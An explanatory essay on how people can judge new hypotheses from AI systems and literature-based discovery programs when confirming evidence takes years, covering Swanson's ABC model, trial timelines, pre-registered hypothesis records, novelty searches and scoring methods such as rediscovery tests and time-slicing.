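# How people can evaluate new hypotheses from AI systems when the answer takes years to arrive

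## Why new hypotheses cannot be checked on arrival

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, a disorder in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too sharply in the cold. He had run no experiment, but had gone through the titles of medical papers and noticed that two groups of researchers, working separately, had each published half of the argument. His method grew into a field called literature-based discovery (LBD), which derives new hypotheses by connecting facts that were published separately.

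AI scientists now do similar work on a far larger scale. These are AI systems that propose hypotheses and may also plan experiments, run them or analyse their results. Anyone who receives such a hypothesis is in the same position as Swanson's first readers, because it may be new and have a citation for every step but still be wrong. The evidence needed to test it can take years or decades to arrive, and in the meantime somebody has to decide whether to spend money and laboratory time on it.

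### The ABC model

Swanson combined findings from two sets of papers to argue that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's. Researchers on Raynaud's had reported that patients tend to have thick blood that flows slowly and platelets that clump together easily. Researchers on fish oil had reported that it contains eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid that makes blood less thick and platelets less likely to clump. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) describes the two sets as disjoint, meaning that no article in one set mentioned or cited an article in the other, and nobody had cited the two together. Swanson called such facts "undiscovered public knowledge".

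The general pattern is the ABC model. Let A be Raynaud's, B blood viscosity and C fish oil. Some papers link A to B, other papers link B to C, and a researcher using the model proposes a link between A and C. (These letters match those in *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature*. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, runs them the other way, with the disease as C.)

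The ABC model's conclusion can be false even when its premises are true, so the inference is not the simple syllogism that Thilakaratne and colleagues call it. Thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing it, in which case thinning the blood would not help the fingers. Or fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter at any dose a person would swallow. People still have to test the model's hypotheses to find out which are true.

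A search can start from one end of the chain or from both. In open discovery, the user gives only A. The system collects the B terms that occur with A, then the C terms that occur with each B, and returns the Cs as possible hypotheses. In closed discovery, the user already suspects a connection between A and C and gives both, and the system looks for Bs that might explain it. Some LBD papers call closed discovery "hypothesis testing", but as Bekhuis explains, the term there means finding support in the literature, and experiments still have to follow.

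Open discovery produces far too many candidates. If 200 B terms occur in the papers on Raynaud's, and 200 further terms occur in the papers on each B, there are 40,000 chains from a single starting point. Another intermediate step with the same branching makes 8 million. Many chains end at the same C, so there are fewer distinct hypotheses, but still far more than a person can read. Pairing all the concepts in a biomedical vocabulary would also produce too many candidates. By 2006 the Unified Medical Language System, a catalogue kept by the US National Library of Medicine, held more than a million biomedical concepts, and a million concepts form about 500 billion pairs. Closed discovery avoids most of this problem because both ends are fixed, but it requires somebody to have had the idea first.

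Developers filter the list by removing words such as "drug" and "treatment", which connect almost everything in medicine to everything else, or by keeping only Cs of one type, such as dietary factors. Then they rank what remains. Thilakaratne and colleagues object that most systems rank by similarity, which favours incremental ideas over surprising ones. Good filters can shorten and improve the list, but the top entry is still a guess.

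### From hand searching to language models

Swanson did his early work by hand. After his work on fish oil, he linked magnesium to migraine, and by 1990, according to *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling*, he had turned the method into a trial-and-error strategy for searching online databases. With Neil Smalheiser he then built Arrowsmith, an interactive program that compared two sets of titles from MEDLINE, the main index of biomedical papers, and listed the terms they shared. A person still went through the list. People had also written the program's stop list of words to ignore, which had grown to nearly 9,500 terms by 2006.

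Others automated more of the process. In 1996, Michael Gordon and Robert Lindsay moved from titles to abstracts and compared statistical measures for choosing terms. Marc Weeber and colleagues mapped words to concepts, so that synonyms counted as one, and used this to suggest that thalidomide might treat chronic hepatitis C and acute pancreatitis, among other diseases. Later systems stored these connections as a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are concepts such as drugs and genes and whose edges are relations taken from papers. A new hypothesis is then a missing edge that may belong in the graph, and a program can learn to predict such edges.

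Meanwhile, other researchers were connecting hypothesis-making machines to laboratory equipment. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces this work to Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. Adam could work in a closed loop partly because yeast grows in about a day, so experiments could soon show whether a hypothesis was wrong.

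The current systems run on large language models. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist directs a group of AI agents that generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, proposed a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. *Nature* published papers on both systems in 2026. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that they do in hours what would take a research team weeks or months.

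Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a well-known case in which José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave Co-Scientist a problem about the spread of antibiotic resistance. Within two days it returned five ranked hypotheses, and the first was the one his team had spent most of a decade working to prove and had not yet published. Penadés could recognise the right answer at once because his laboratory had already done that work. At five hypotheses every two days, one user could collect about 900 a year, nearly all on questions where nobody has done such work.

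### How long the evidence takes

The ground truth for a hypothesis is the evidence that finally settles whether it is right. For a claim that a treatment helps patients, this is usually a large clinical trial, and researchers first gather weaker evidence that takes less time to obtain. The durations below are rough and vary considerably between diseases.

| Level of evidence | What a good result shows | Typical duration |
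|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | The treatment has the desired effect on cells in a dish | Weeks to months |
| Animal study | The effect survives in a living body, with a liver and an immune system | Months to two years |
| Small human trial | People tolerate the treatment, and some early measure of the disease improves | One to three years |
| Large human trial | Patients who get the treatment fare better than similar patients who do not | Two to five years, longer for slow diseases |

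A new drug that passes every level of testing commonly takes a decade or more, including the time for funding, permissions and manufacture. Fish oil took less time because people already ate it, and clinicians tested Swanson's idea within a few years.

Large trials take a long time because researchers must wait for enough outcomes, such as heart attacks, to occur, and no amount of intelligence makes them occur sooner. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a heart attack each year, and a new drug would prevent a quarter of these. To have an 80% chance of detecting that benefit at the usual 5% significance level, a trial must record about 380 heart attacks across its two groups. At these rates that takes some 43,000 patient-years, or 10,000 patients followed for more than four years. Doubling the number of patients would halve the wait, but the organisers would first have to recruit them. AI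 may help with recruitment, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points to systems that search health records for suitable patients.

Work at the lower levels is quicker but also hard to speed up. Cell lines need time to grow, whether a person or a machine tends them. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the Stanford biomedical data scientist James Zou says that automated laboratories can so far run only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate.

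A good result at one level doesn't show that a hypothesis will hold at the next. Gary Peltz, also at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He picked two candidates himself and Co-Scientist picked three. Google DeepMind reports that in tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's choices helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. The result is impressive for cell culture, but whether either drug helps a person with a scarred liver has to be tested at the other three levels.

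In mathematics, by contrast, a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can then check every step, often within minutes. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. They also have to understand the proof, and this work is growing as AI systems produce more proofs. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that when a check takes little time or money, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates, score them all and keep the best. AI systems have improved results on decades-old open problems this way. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If a trial of fish oil finds no benefit, researchers may still not know, after years of waiting, whether fish oil doesn't work, the dose was too low or the patients were too ill.

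### Why a better judge still has to wait

In AI safety, scalable oversight means methods that let people with limited time or skill supervise AI work they could not fully check alone. For example, two AI systems might argue opposite sides before a human judge, or a system might break a long task into pieces small enough for a person to check. These methods work best when the signs of an error are in the work itself. A judge with more skill or help has a better chance of finding a bug in a program or a false step in a proof, because the error is in the material being checked.

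Suppose a judge with the best possible assistance had received Swanson's hypothesis in 1986. The judge could confirm that every cited paper existed and that its findings matched Swanson's account of them. This check is especially worthwhile with language models. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads the Co-Scientist project, warns that one invented claim deep in a long output can invalidate all of it. The judge could also look for patients whose blood had become thinner for some other reason and ask whether their fingers had improved. After that, reading more would not help, because whether fish oil relieves Raynaud's depends on what happens to patients who take it, and nobody had yet run that experiment.

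Better judgement reduces the doubt about new hypotheses, perhaps by a lot, because experiments are often predictable and a good enough judge might forecast many of them from existing data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein program, already predicts structures that researchers once had to measure one by one. But people trust AlphaFold because they could compare its predictions with structures that laboratories had measured, and with medical hypotheses that comparison is slow. Researchers can evaluate a method for checking proofs in one day by planting errors in a thousand proofs and counting how many it catches, but to learn how often a judge is right about new treatments, they have to wait for the trials.

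The delay also means that until an experiment is run, people have only the argument for a hypothesis to judge it by, and language models are very good at producing persuasive arguments. King remarks that an experiment may be noisy, but the physical world is not trying to deceive the scientist. Arguing also can't change an experiment's result.

### The growing backlog

Slow tests matter more when hypotheses arrive quickly. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

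These are scientists' own impressions, and the sample came from online panels, so Hall cautions that it may contain too many frequent users of AI. The survey also does not show whether the waiting hypotheses are any good. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, acknowledged this to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, though he suspects that many are worth considering. Still, the answers fit what one would expect when ideas become easier to produce but experiments remain as hard to run as before.

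Checking takes time even before any experiment begins. Among scientists who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time verifying its output. The average saving is nearly seven hours a week, so a quarter is about an hour and three quarters.

A laboratory with more plausible ideas than it can test has to choose among them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes weighing how plausible each idea is, what it would cost to pursue, and how much a result would reduce uncertainty. That is sensible advice, but the first quantity is exactly what nobody can observe yet. People therefore fall back on proxies, meaning any measures available before the ground truth and used in its place. A reader with a new hypothesis in hand can turn to these, roughly in this order:

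1. A precise written version of the hypothesis and a search for earlier work, which can establish that it is new, though not that it is true.
2. The system's record on past discoveries, for example through time-slicing, where researchers give it only the literature up to a cutoff date and score its proposals against later papers. The record counts for little if later knowledge has leaked into the test.
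3. Ratings by experts in the field.
4. Checks of the reasoning and citations that people make with the help of other AI systems.
5. Laboratory results for the few hypotheses that somebody selects for testing.
6. Early and partial findings that come in while the larger trials are still running.

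## Writing the hypothesis down and checking that it is new

Hypotheses that take ten years to test have to be worded so that a stranger can score them at the end, but many are not. Ronald Kostoff, who ran text-mining studies at the US Office of Naval Research, made a typical proposal in *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?* (2008). Other researchers had reported that cereal fibre raises levels of the hormone adiponectin in people with diabetes, and that adiponectin protects heart muscle cells from overgrowth. Kostoff concluded that fibre "could potentially contribute to ameliorating cardiac hypertrophy", an enlargement of the heart muscle.

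This idea follows the ABC model again, with adiponectin as B, and it is reasonable, but no trial could show that it was wrong. If patients' hearts stayed the same size, a defender could say that the patients ate too little fibre, or that "could potentially" is not a definite prediction.

### A record that someone can score later

Whoever receives a hypothesis should fill in the missing details the same day, before there is any result to explain away, and store them with a public timestamp. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how this might look if the fibre hypothesis arrived today.

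| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Entities | 15 grams a day of added wheat-bran fibre, and the mass of the heart's left ventricle as measured by MRI |
| Direction and size of effect | Fibre reduces that mass by at least 5% over a year, compared with a low-fibre placebo |
| Population or model system | Adults with type 2 diabetes and an enlarged left ventricle |
| Mechanism | Fibre raises adiponectin, which restrains the growth of heart muscle cells |
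| Confirming observation | A randomised trial whose best estimate is a reduction of 5% or more, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero |
| Refuting observation | A randomised trial whose 95% confidence interval excludes a reduction of 5% or more |
| Probability | 10% that somebody completes such a trial by the deadline, and 15% that it confirms the hypothesis if they do |
| Deadline | 31 December 2036 |
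| System version | The program or model, its version and settings, the full prompt, and the literature it could search |
| Human contributions | Who chose the disease, what they told the system, and how many other proposals they discarded |

Suppose the trial finds a 1% reduction, with a confidence interval running from a 2% increase to a 4% reduction. The hypothesis has failed, because even the largest reduction in the interval is below 5%. If the interval ran from a 2% increase to an 8% reduction, the trial would have been too small to show whether the hypothesis was right.

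The record needs two probabilities because most hypotheses will never be tested. Here the chance that somebody runs the trial is 10%, and the chance that it succeeds if run is 15%, so the chance of both is 1.5%. If the record held only the 1.5%, a reader in 2036 who found no trial might conclude that the sceptics had been right about fibre, when the correct entry would be "untested". People can check the 15% across many hypotheses. If 200 hypotheses received that figure and went to trial, about 30 should succeed.

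The direction of the effect is easy to leave out, because many LBD programs return only a pair of terms. Jonathan Wren and colleagues' program found many indirect connections between cardiac hypertrophy and chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic drug, and they inferred that the drug might slow the disease. Kostoff objected that chlorpromazine has a history of harming the heart, and that a program counting connections would rank it highly for that reason too. A record saying only that the two were "linked" would be scored as correct whether the drug helped patients or hurt them.

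The mechanism needs its own line because a treatment can work for a reason other than the one proposed. If the patients' hearts shrank but their adiponectin stayed the same, the claim about fibre would be right but the explanation would be wrong.

People also tend to understate their own part. *Literature-Related Discovery* (Kostoff, Block and colleagues, 2007) reported about 130 potential treatments for Raynaud's, far more than anyone had before. To find them, people looked through about 270,000 phrases by eye. Anyone who credited the 130 to the software would expect too much of it next time.

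### Four separate questions

When somebody calls a hypothesis promising, they may mean that it is new, that it is probably true, that it would matter, or that it can be tested. A hypothesis can pass any one of these and fail the other three:

- **New:** "An undetectable force makes fish oil work slightly better on Tuesdays." Probably nobody has said this before, but there is no reason to believe it, it would hardly matter, and no experiment could check it.
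- **True:** "Some medieval sailors had cold fingers at sea." This is certainly true, but it is no news, it helps nobody, and it is too late to measure their fingers.
- **Important:** "An undetectable imbalance of the humours causes every disease." It would transform medicine, but it is ancient, baseless and impossible to test.
- **Testable:** "Touching toads gives people warts." A test would be easy, but the belief is old, false and of little consequence.

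Real hypotheses fail less completely, so their failures are harder to see. Dimitar Hristovski and colleagues used a program that found similarities between Huntington's disease and diabetes, including low insulin, and suggested insulin as a treatment for Huntington's. The idea seems to have been new and would matter a great deal if it worked. But a Huntington's specialist told Kostoff that the problem is how the body releases insulin, and that there was no reason to expect insulin injections to treat the disease. One specialist's opinion is weaker evidence than a trial, but getting it took only a message.

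Kostoff also asks why, if a link is promising, none of the many researchers working on related topics has reported it. This is worth asking an expert, since nobody may have thought of connecting the two sets of papers, or people may have thought of it and seen no use in it. The question alone is not a reason to reject a hypothesis, because it applies to every new one.

Chlorpromazine failed on importance. Wren's group found that it reduced heart enlargement in mice. But its side effects in people include seizures and dangerous heart rhythms, and two specialists told Kostoff that the evidence did not justify pursuing it for patients.

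The further a hypothesis departs from what people know, the more surprising it is and, other things being equal, the less likely it is to be right. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues give the example of dexamethasone, a steroid that helps patients with COVID-19. The hypothesis that similar steroids also help is close to what is already known, so it is likely to be true but unlikely to interest anyone in the field.

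### Searching for earlier work

A reader can make more immediate progress on novelty than on the other three questions. Swanson advised looking for papers that connect A and C directly before looking for indirect links, since a direct report may change or remove the problem. A search can prove that a hypothesis is old but can't fully prove that it is new, so the record should list the databases, the queries and the date.

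Kostoff proposes four steps as a minimum:

1. Search the papers on the disease for any mention of the treatment, using at least Medline and the Science Citation Index.
2. Look through the papers that cite the work on the treatment, in case one of them mentions the disease.
3. Search patents.
4. Ask experts on the disease whether they have met the idea before, and experts on the treatment whether it could carry over.

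The most common mistake is to search for too few names. In 2004, Padmini Srinivasan and colleagues proposed curcumin, a component of turmeric, for retinal diseases, Crohn's disease and multiple sclerosis. Their program used only the subject headings that indexers assign to each Medline article from a fixed list of about 22,500. Kostoff searched the words of the articles and found earlier proposals for all three uses, including a 2002 paper on multiple sclerosis and herbal eye drops that had been around since the 1990s. Indexers overlook some headings, and the newest articles have none yet. A proper search for Crohn's disease would pair every name for the substance (curcumin, curcuminoid, turmeric, *Curcuma*) with every name for the disease (Crohn's disease, colitis, ulcerative colitis, inflammatory bowel disease), for a total of 16 pairs. Language models can suggest names that a searcher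 would not think of.

Older work is harder to find. Swanson is well known for connecting magnesium to migraine in 1988, but he discussed two earlier reports of the link that year and again in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011). A 1973 German article described ten patients whose attacks stopped after magnesium injections, and a 1967 book claimed the same success in six sentences. As late as 1987, a search of Medline titles for "magnesium" and "migraine" returned only the 1973 article. Kostoff and colleagues note that almost no Medline records from before 1975 include an abstract. A word search of that period therefore covers little more than titles and headings.

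Patents take longer to read because their claims are so broad, but when Kostoff and colleagues checked their own candidates, they found most of the earlier claims in the patent search. The four steps leave out trial registries, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which should be included. A registered trial shows that somebody had the idea before any paper appeared, and one that stopped early or never reported results may be the only public sign that the idea failed. No database contains work that a laboratory hasn't published yet, as was the case with Penadés's answer on antibiotic resistance, which is another reason to ask people in the field.

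The searcher also has to decide how close an earlier claim must be to count. In 1984, two years before Swanson's paper on Raynaud's, a group reported that fish oil improved blood viscosity in patients with peripheral vascular disease, a category in which many hospitals include Raynaud's. Kostoff and colleagues therefore call Swanson's hypothesis an incremental discovery at best. That seems a little harsh, because none of the earlier papers they cite mentioned Raynaud's, and blood vessels that go into spasm are a different problem from arteries clogged with fatty deposits. But a reader in 1986 should have been told about the 1984 paper. In such cases, the searcher can name the nearest earlier claim in the record and state how the new hypothesis differs. Finding that claim means searching the whole class a drug belongs to, or the other members of a gene's family and pathway.

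### Kostoff's letter of 2007

In 2006, Meliha Yetisgen-Yildiz and Wanda Pratt published a paper in the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics* describing LitLinker, an LBD program that also worked from subject headings. They ran it on Medline articles from before 2004 and presented one discovery in detail for each of Alzheimer's, migraine and schizophrenia. The next year, Kostoff argued in a short letter in the same journal, "Validating discovery in literature-based discovery", that none of the three was a discovery.

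Kostoff searched for the connections using only the authors' own terms, without synonyms, and reported several earlier references for Alzheimer's and for migraine, and a patent for schizophrenia. Moreau (2023) cites the case in *Literature-based discovery* as part of a wider criticism of the field's evaluation methods, and points out that the authors had studied these examples closely and that reviewers had presumably checked them. Nobody had questioned the examples before the letter.

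Pratt and Yetisgen-Yildiz (2007) replied in the same issue. According to Kostoff and colleagues, they argued that the patent check was too harsh because LBD programs of the time searched Medline and not patents. Kostoff and colleagues answered that a discovery should be new enough to patent. They would have objected much less to the narrower claim that a search of Medline had found no earlier work.

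The reply is reasonable if the aim is to score the program, because a program that derives a connection from the papers it was given has succeeded, even if a patent already describes that connection. But a laboratory about to spend money on the idea needs to know about the patent. Even ignoring patents, the letter's objection seems to hold for two of the three cases, since Kostoff mentions a patent only for schizophrenia.

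### What counts as a discovery

This exchange reflects a disagreement about what LBD is supposed to find. For Kostoff, a discovery is an interesting and plausible link that nobody has stated before. Swanson came to think that links that had been stated but ignored were worth finding too. Before 1988, only two papers had cited the 1973 migraine article, and none had cited two other reports on magnesium and migraine. In the ten years after Swanson discussed the three reports, they received about 57 citations, nearly all from papers that also cited Swanson.

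Smalheiser and Torvik (2008), in *The Place of Literature-Based Discovery in Contemporary Scientific Practice*, argue that literature-based discovery (LBD) may have set itself an impossible standard by demanding findings that are true, new, unnoticed and non-trivial all at once. While searching for links between two areas of genetics, they found a neglected Russian report suggesting that RNA copied from certain repeated stretches of DNA might turn down the activity of genes containing the same repeats. They thought the idea plausible and testable, but no grant covered the experiments. They conclude that people should not judge an LBD prediction by whether anyone tests it, or even by whether it turns out to be true. They are right about testing, since funding decides much of what gets tested. Setting truth aside may suit a tool for exploring the literature, but someone choosing a treatment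 needs to know whether the prediction is true.

The definition of "new" can change a system's score several times over. Suppose a system proposes 100 links, and a thorough search shows that researchers have already studied 50 of them well. Of the rest, 20 have been suggested but not tested, 10 appear with supporting results in reports that everyone ignored, and 20 have never been stated.

| What counts as a discovery | Score | How a developer could inflate it |
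|---|---|---|
| Only links never stated | 20% | Search less thoroughly, or propose odd pairs |
| These, plus links stated but ignored | 30% | Be generous about what counts as ignored |
| All of these, plus links stated but untested | 50% | Repeat speculation from the ends of papers |
| Any link the system predicts | 100% | No effort needed |

The definition in the last row comes from a real paper. *Computational Literature-based Discovery for Natural Products Research* counts any predicted relationship between concepts as a discovery, so it finds 91 groups of discoveries in 57 publications. This definition is acceptable for cataloguing what people have proposed, but it doesn't measure how well the systems work.

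The strictest definition has a weakness too, because links that nobody has stated are extremely common. In a small unfinished experiment, Swanson paired 18 substances with 47 diseases, nearly all chosen at random, and searched, mainly by title, for articles from 1965 to 1987 that mentioned both. He found none for 789 of the 846 pairs, so a program that paired terms at random would score 93% for novelty on this check. Kostoff's requirement that a link also be plausible and interesting is meant to exclude such pairs, but somebody has to judge whether a link meets it, because a literature search can't settle that.

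Swanson then looked for neglected work among the remaining 57 pairs, keeping pairs with no more than five articles and, within those pairs, only articles cited no more than five times before 1988. Nine pairs were left, and Swanson admitted that the limit of five articles was somewhat arbitrary. A limit of two or ten would have produced a different number of "ignored" discoveries from the same literature. Developers can avoid much of this problem by publishing the separate counts (20, 10, 20 and 50 in the example above) and the searches behind them, so that readers can apply whichever definition suits their purpose.

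## Testing the system on past discoveries

A search for earlier work can show that a hypothesis is probably new. How often the system has been right before gives a first indication of whether the hypothesis might be true. Few systems have run long enough to have a track record, so researchers create one by testing the system on past periods, for which they already know what scientists later published.

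A test on past discoveries measures how often the system is right, not whether any single hypothesis is true. If the system was right one time in ten, a new hypothesis from it starts with about a 10% probability of being right, provided the new question resembles those in the test. Other evidence can then raise or lower that probability. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as being right.

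### Rediscovering Swanson's results

The older method is the rediscovery test, which uses one known discovery at a time:

1. Pick a discovery, such as the link between migraine and magnesium, and find out when somebody first proposed it.
2. Give the system only literature from before that date, and remove any paper that already connects the two.
3. For open discovery, enter "migraine" and see how high magnesium comes in the list. For closed discovery, enter both and see whether the system finds sensible connecting terms.

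In *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, Preiss and Stevenson (2017) tested their system on seven past discoveries, all from the work of Swanson and Smalheiser. The system used relations such as "X treats Y", which the program SemRep had extracted from Medline. The system linked two concepts if both had such a relation to a third.

The table shows how many connecting concepts the system found under two settings. The looser setting only merged synonyms. The stricter one also removed 70 categories of concept that seemed unlikely to be useful, and cut the link between any two concepts that each had a very large number of connections.

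| Target | Literature searched | Papers removed for linking the pair directly | Connecting concepts, looser setting | Connecting concepts, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine and magnesium | 1980–1984 | 0 | 76 | 47 |
| Raynaud's and fish oil | 1960–1985 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Somatomedin C (a growth factor) and arginine | 1960–1989 | 27 | 221 | 114 |
| Magnesium deficiency and neurologic disease | 1960–1994 | 0 | 97 | 38 |
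| Alzheimer's and estrogen | 1960–1995 | 25 | 485 | 0 |
| Alzheimer's and indomethacin (an anti-inflammatory drug) | 1966–1996 | 6 | 356 | 0 |
| Schizophrenia and an enzyme, calcium-independent phospholipase A2 | 1960–1997 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The looser setting connected six of the seven pairs and the stricter one only three. But the two concepts that linked Raynaud's to fish oil in the looser setting were "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". A tester who recorded only whether the system reached fish oil would have given it full credit, even though neither concept was a good reason to make the link. The proper connections were missing partly because the vocabulary listed Raynaud's disease and Raynaud's phenomenon as separate concepts, and partly because SemRep had not extracted the necessary relations. Testers should therefore read the connecting terms as well as count them.

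When Preiss and Stevenson allowed chains with two connecting concepts in a row, blood viscosity reappeared between fish oil and Raynaud's, along with many other concepts. Even after they removed the 70 categories, 217,834 of these chains connected Alzheimer's and estrogen. With that many chains between two heavily studied subjects, it would be surprising if a system failed to connect them.

The papers removed in the middle column are another reason for doubt. Twenty-five mentioned both estrogen and Alzheimer's, and 27 mentioned both somatomedin C and arginine, though some may not have related the two terms. Removing these papers is a reasonable way to create a gap for the system to fill, but it makes the gap partly artificial, and the remaining papers may have been written by people who knew about the link.

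Seven targets are also too few to show which setting is better. Even if they were a random sample of discoveries, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be 42% to nearly 100% for a score of six out of seven, and 10% to 82% for three out of seven. These ranges overlap too much to separate the two settings.

LBD produced all seven targets, so they are the kind of discovery that LBD is good at finding. Developers also know the targets, so they can adjust a program until magnesium ranks near the top without intending to cheat. Moreau contrasts this with clinical trials, where double-blinding keeps researchers' expectations from affecting the outcome. He adds that Swanson had both Raynaud's and migraine, so even the original choice of problems was not neutral. Rediscovering one of these links shows that a program can repeat Swanson's reasoning, regardless of whether later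 trials supported the treatment.

### Newer targets from cancer research

One remedy is to find better targets, as Pyysalo, Baker and colleagues did for their cancer-research system in *LION LBD* (2018). They began with 50 discoveries from journals published between 2006 and 2016 that fitted the pattern A–B–C. They kept the 16 for which, in some earlier year, at least 100 papers had mentioned A with B, at least 100 had mentioned B with C, and few or none had mentioned A with C. Specialists then rejected those they thought too obvious or not novel enough, which left five. One of these connects Nrf2, a protein that responds to oxidative stress, with pancreatic cancer.

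These targets are better than Swanson's because they are recent, specialists vetted them, and they did not come from LBD. However, there are only five, and the selection excluded 34 of the 50 discoveries because they had no suitable chain in the earlier literature. The filter was strict, but this suggests that a system based on the ABC model may have little chance of making many real discoveries, however well it does on these five.

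Pyysalo and colleagues gave their system only literature published at least five years before each discovery. It found every target, including five of Swanson's, but it returned up to 137,522 candidates for a single question, so a target was useful only if it ranked high. Rank depended heavily on the formula used, and the median for the cancer targets ranged from 15 to almost 119,000 across the 48 formulas they tried. The formula that did best on Swanson's targets gave them a median rank of 5, but it gave the cancer targets a median rank of 125.

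They chose a default formula after seeing these results, with median ranks of 29 and 6. With 48 formulas and ten targets, some formula was likely to do well by luck, and the scores don't show how the chosen one would do on a new target. Crichton, Baker and colleagues (2020) used the same cases in *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery* and relied more heavily on the known answers. They checked each neural network against the test case every five rounds of training, 30 times in all, and reported the best result. Somebody with a new question can't choose when to stop training this way, because they have no known answer to check against.

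A target's rank also doesn't measure the quality of the candidates above it. When Pyysalo and colleagues examined 50 of the highly ranked candidates from open discovery by hand, they judged 17 to be potential new connections. The most common error was a link that specialists already knew. At that rate, nine or ten of the 28 candidates above a target at rank 29 would be potential new connections, but the rediscovery test would count them all as misses.

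### Time-slicing

Time-slicing replaces the few famous targets with everything that scientists published after a cutoff date. Moreau credits the idea to Hristovski and colleagues in 2001. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt turned it into a general method in 2009, two years after Kostoff's letter about their own discoveries. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a cutoff date and decide what counts as a link. It could be that one abstract mentions both concepts, that a program extracts a relation between them, or that a curated database lists the pair.
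2. Run the system on the literature up to the cutoff, and discard any proposed pair that this literature already links. Let P be the number of proposals left.
3. Collect all the links that first appear after the cutoff. This is the answer key. Let G be the number of links in it.
4. Count the proposals that are also in the answer key. These are the matches. Let M be their number.

Then:

precision = M ÷ P

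recall = M ÷ G

Some papers combine precision and recall in the F-measure, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high.

Preiss and Stevenson applied this to Medline with a cutoff at the end of 2005 and an answer key of 1,193,495 pairs from 2006 to 2015. Their stricter setting, which had connected only three of the seven famous pairs, had the best F-measure on this test. It proposed 131,199,050 pairs, of which 213,193 appeared in the later literature.

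precision = 213,193 ÷ 131,199,050 = 0.16%

recall = 213,193 ÷ 1,193,495 = 17.9%

With the stricter setting, a user would have to go through about 615 candidates for each match, and the system would still miss more than four-fifths of the links that scientists later reported. The looser setting found 44% of those links but produced more than a billion proposals. Adding chains with two connecting concepts to the stricter setting produced another 954 million proposals but only 14,805 more matches, or about one match per 64,000 proposals.

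### Beating chance is not enough

The system's 0.16% match rate is about 160 times the rate expected from random guessing. This estimate assumes that every pair of concepts is equally likely to be drawn and that so few pairs were already linked in 2005 that they can be ignored. The full vocabulary contained 484,924 concepts, which form about 117.6 billion pairs. The answer key contained 1,193,495 of these, so a random pair would match about once in 98,500 tries.

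This estimate is probably too generous, because many of those concepts hardly ever appear, and a sensible guesser would leave them out. Preiss and Stevenson give an average of 2,232 proposals per term, which implies that the proposals involved only about 58,800 terms. These form 1.73 billion pairs. If the whole answer key fell among them, a random pair would match once in about 1,450 tries, and the system would have done only 2.4 times better than chance. Some of the key must lie outside this smaller vocabulary, so a random pair would match less often than that. But at least 227,998 of the key's pairs lie inside, since the run with longer chains found that many, so the system did at most about 12 times better than chance.

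The same result can therefore be 160 times better than chance or less than 12 times better, depending on which concepts the guesser may use. Developers who report such a multiple should also state the guesser's vocabulary and limit it to concepts that the system could have paired.

A system that really was 160 times better than chance would still be of little use here, because 160 times a tiny probability is still small. A specialist who spent ten minutes on each candidate would need over 100 hours to find one match. For one candidate in ten to match, the system would have to be nearly 10,000 times better than the lower chance rate. Preiss and Stevenson themselves question whether precision and recall are good measures for systems of this size.

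### Scoring the top of the list

The calculation above treats all 131 million proposals alike, but a user checks only those near the top of the list. Crichton and colleagues point out that it hardly matters if a correct candidate is ranked 200th or 900th, since nobody will pay to test either. Most recent papers therefore use measures that depend on the order of the candidates. Suppose a system ranks ten candidates, and the answer key contains three of them, at ranks 2, 5 and 10.

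| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at k | The share of the top k candidates that match | For k = 5, 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 ÷ the rank of the first match | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
| Average precision | The precision at the rank of each match, averaged over all links in the key | (1/2 + 2/5 + 3/10) ÷ 3 = 0.40 |
| R-precision | The precision at k, where k is the number of links in the key | 1 ÷ 3 = 33% |
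| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Of all ways to pair a match with a non-match, the share in which the match ranks higher | 10 ÷ 21 = 0.48 |

Researchers repeat this for many starting terms and average the results, which is why papers report "mean reciprocal rank" and "mean average precision". This list's AUC is slightly worse than the roughly 0.5 that a random order gives, even though a user who reads only the first two entries finds a match. AUC gives as much weight to the bottom of the list as to the top, so precision at k is more useful for choosing what to test, with k set to the number of candidates the laboratory can test.

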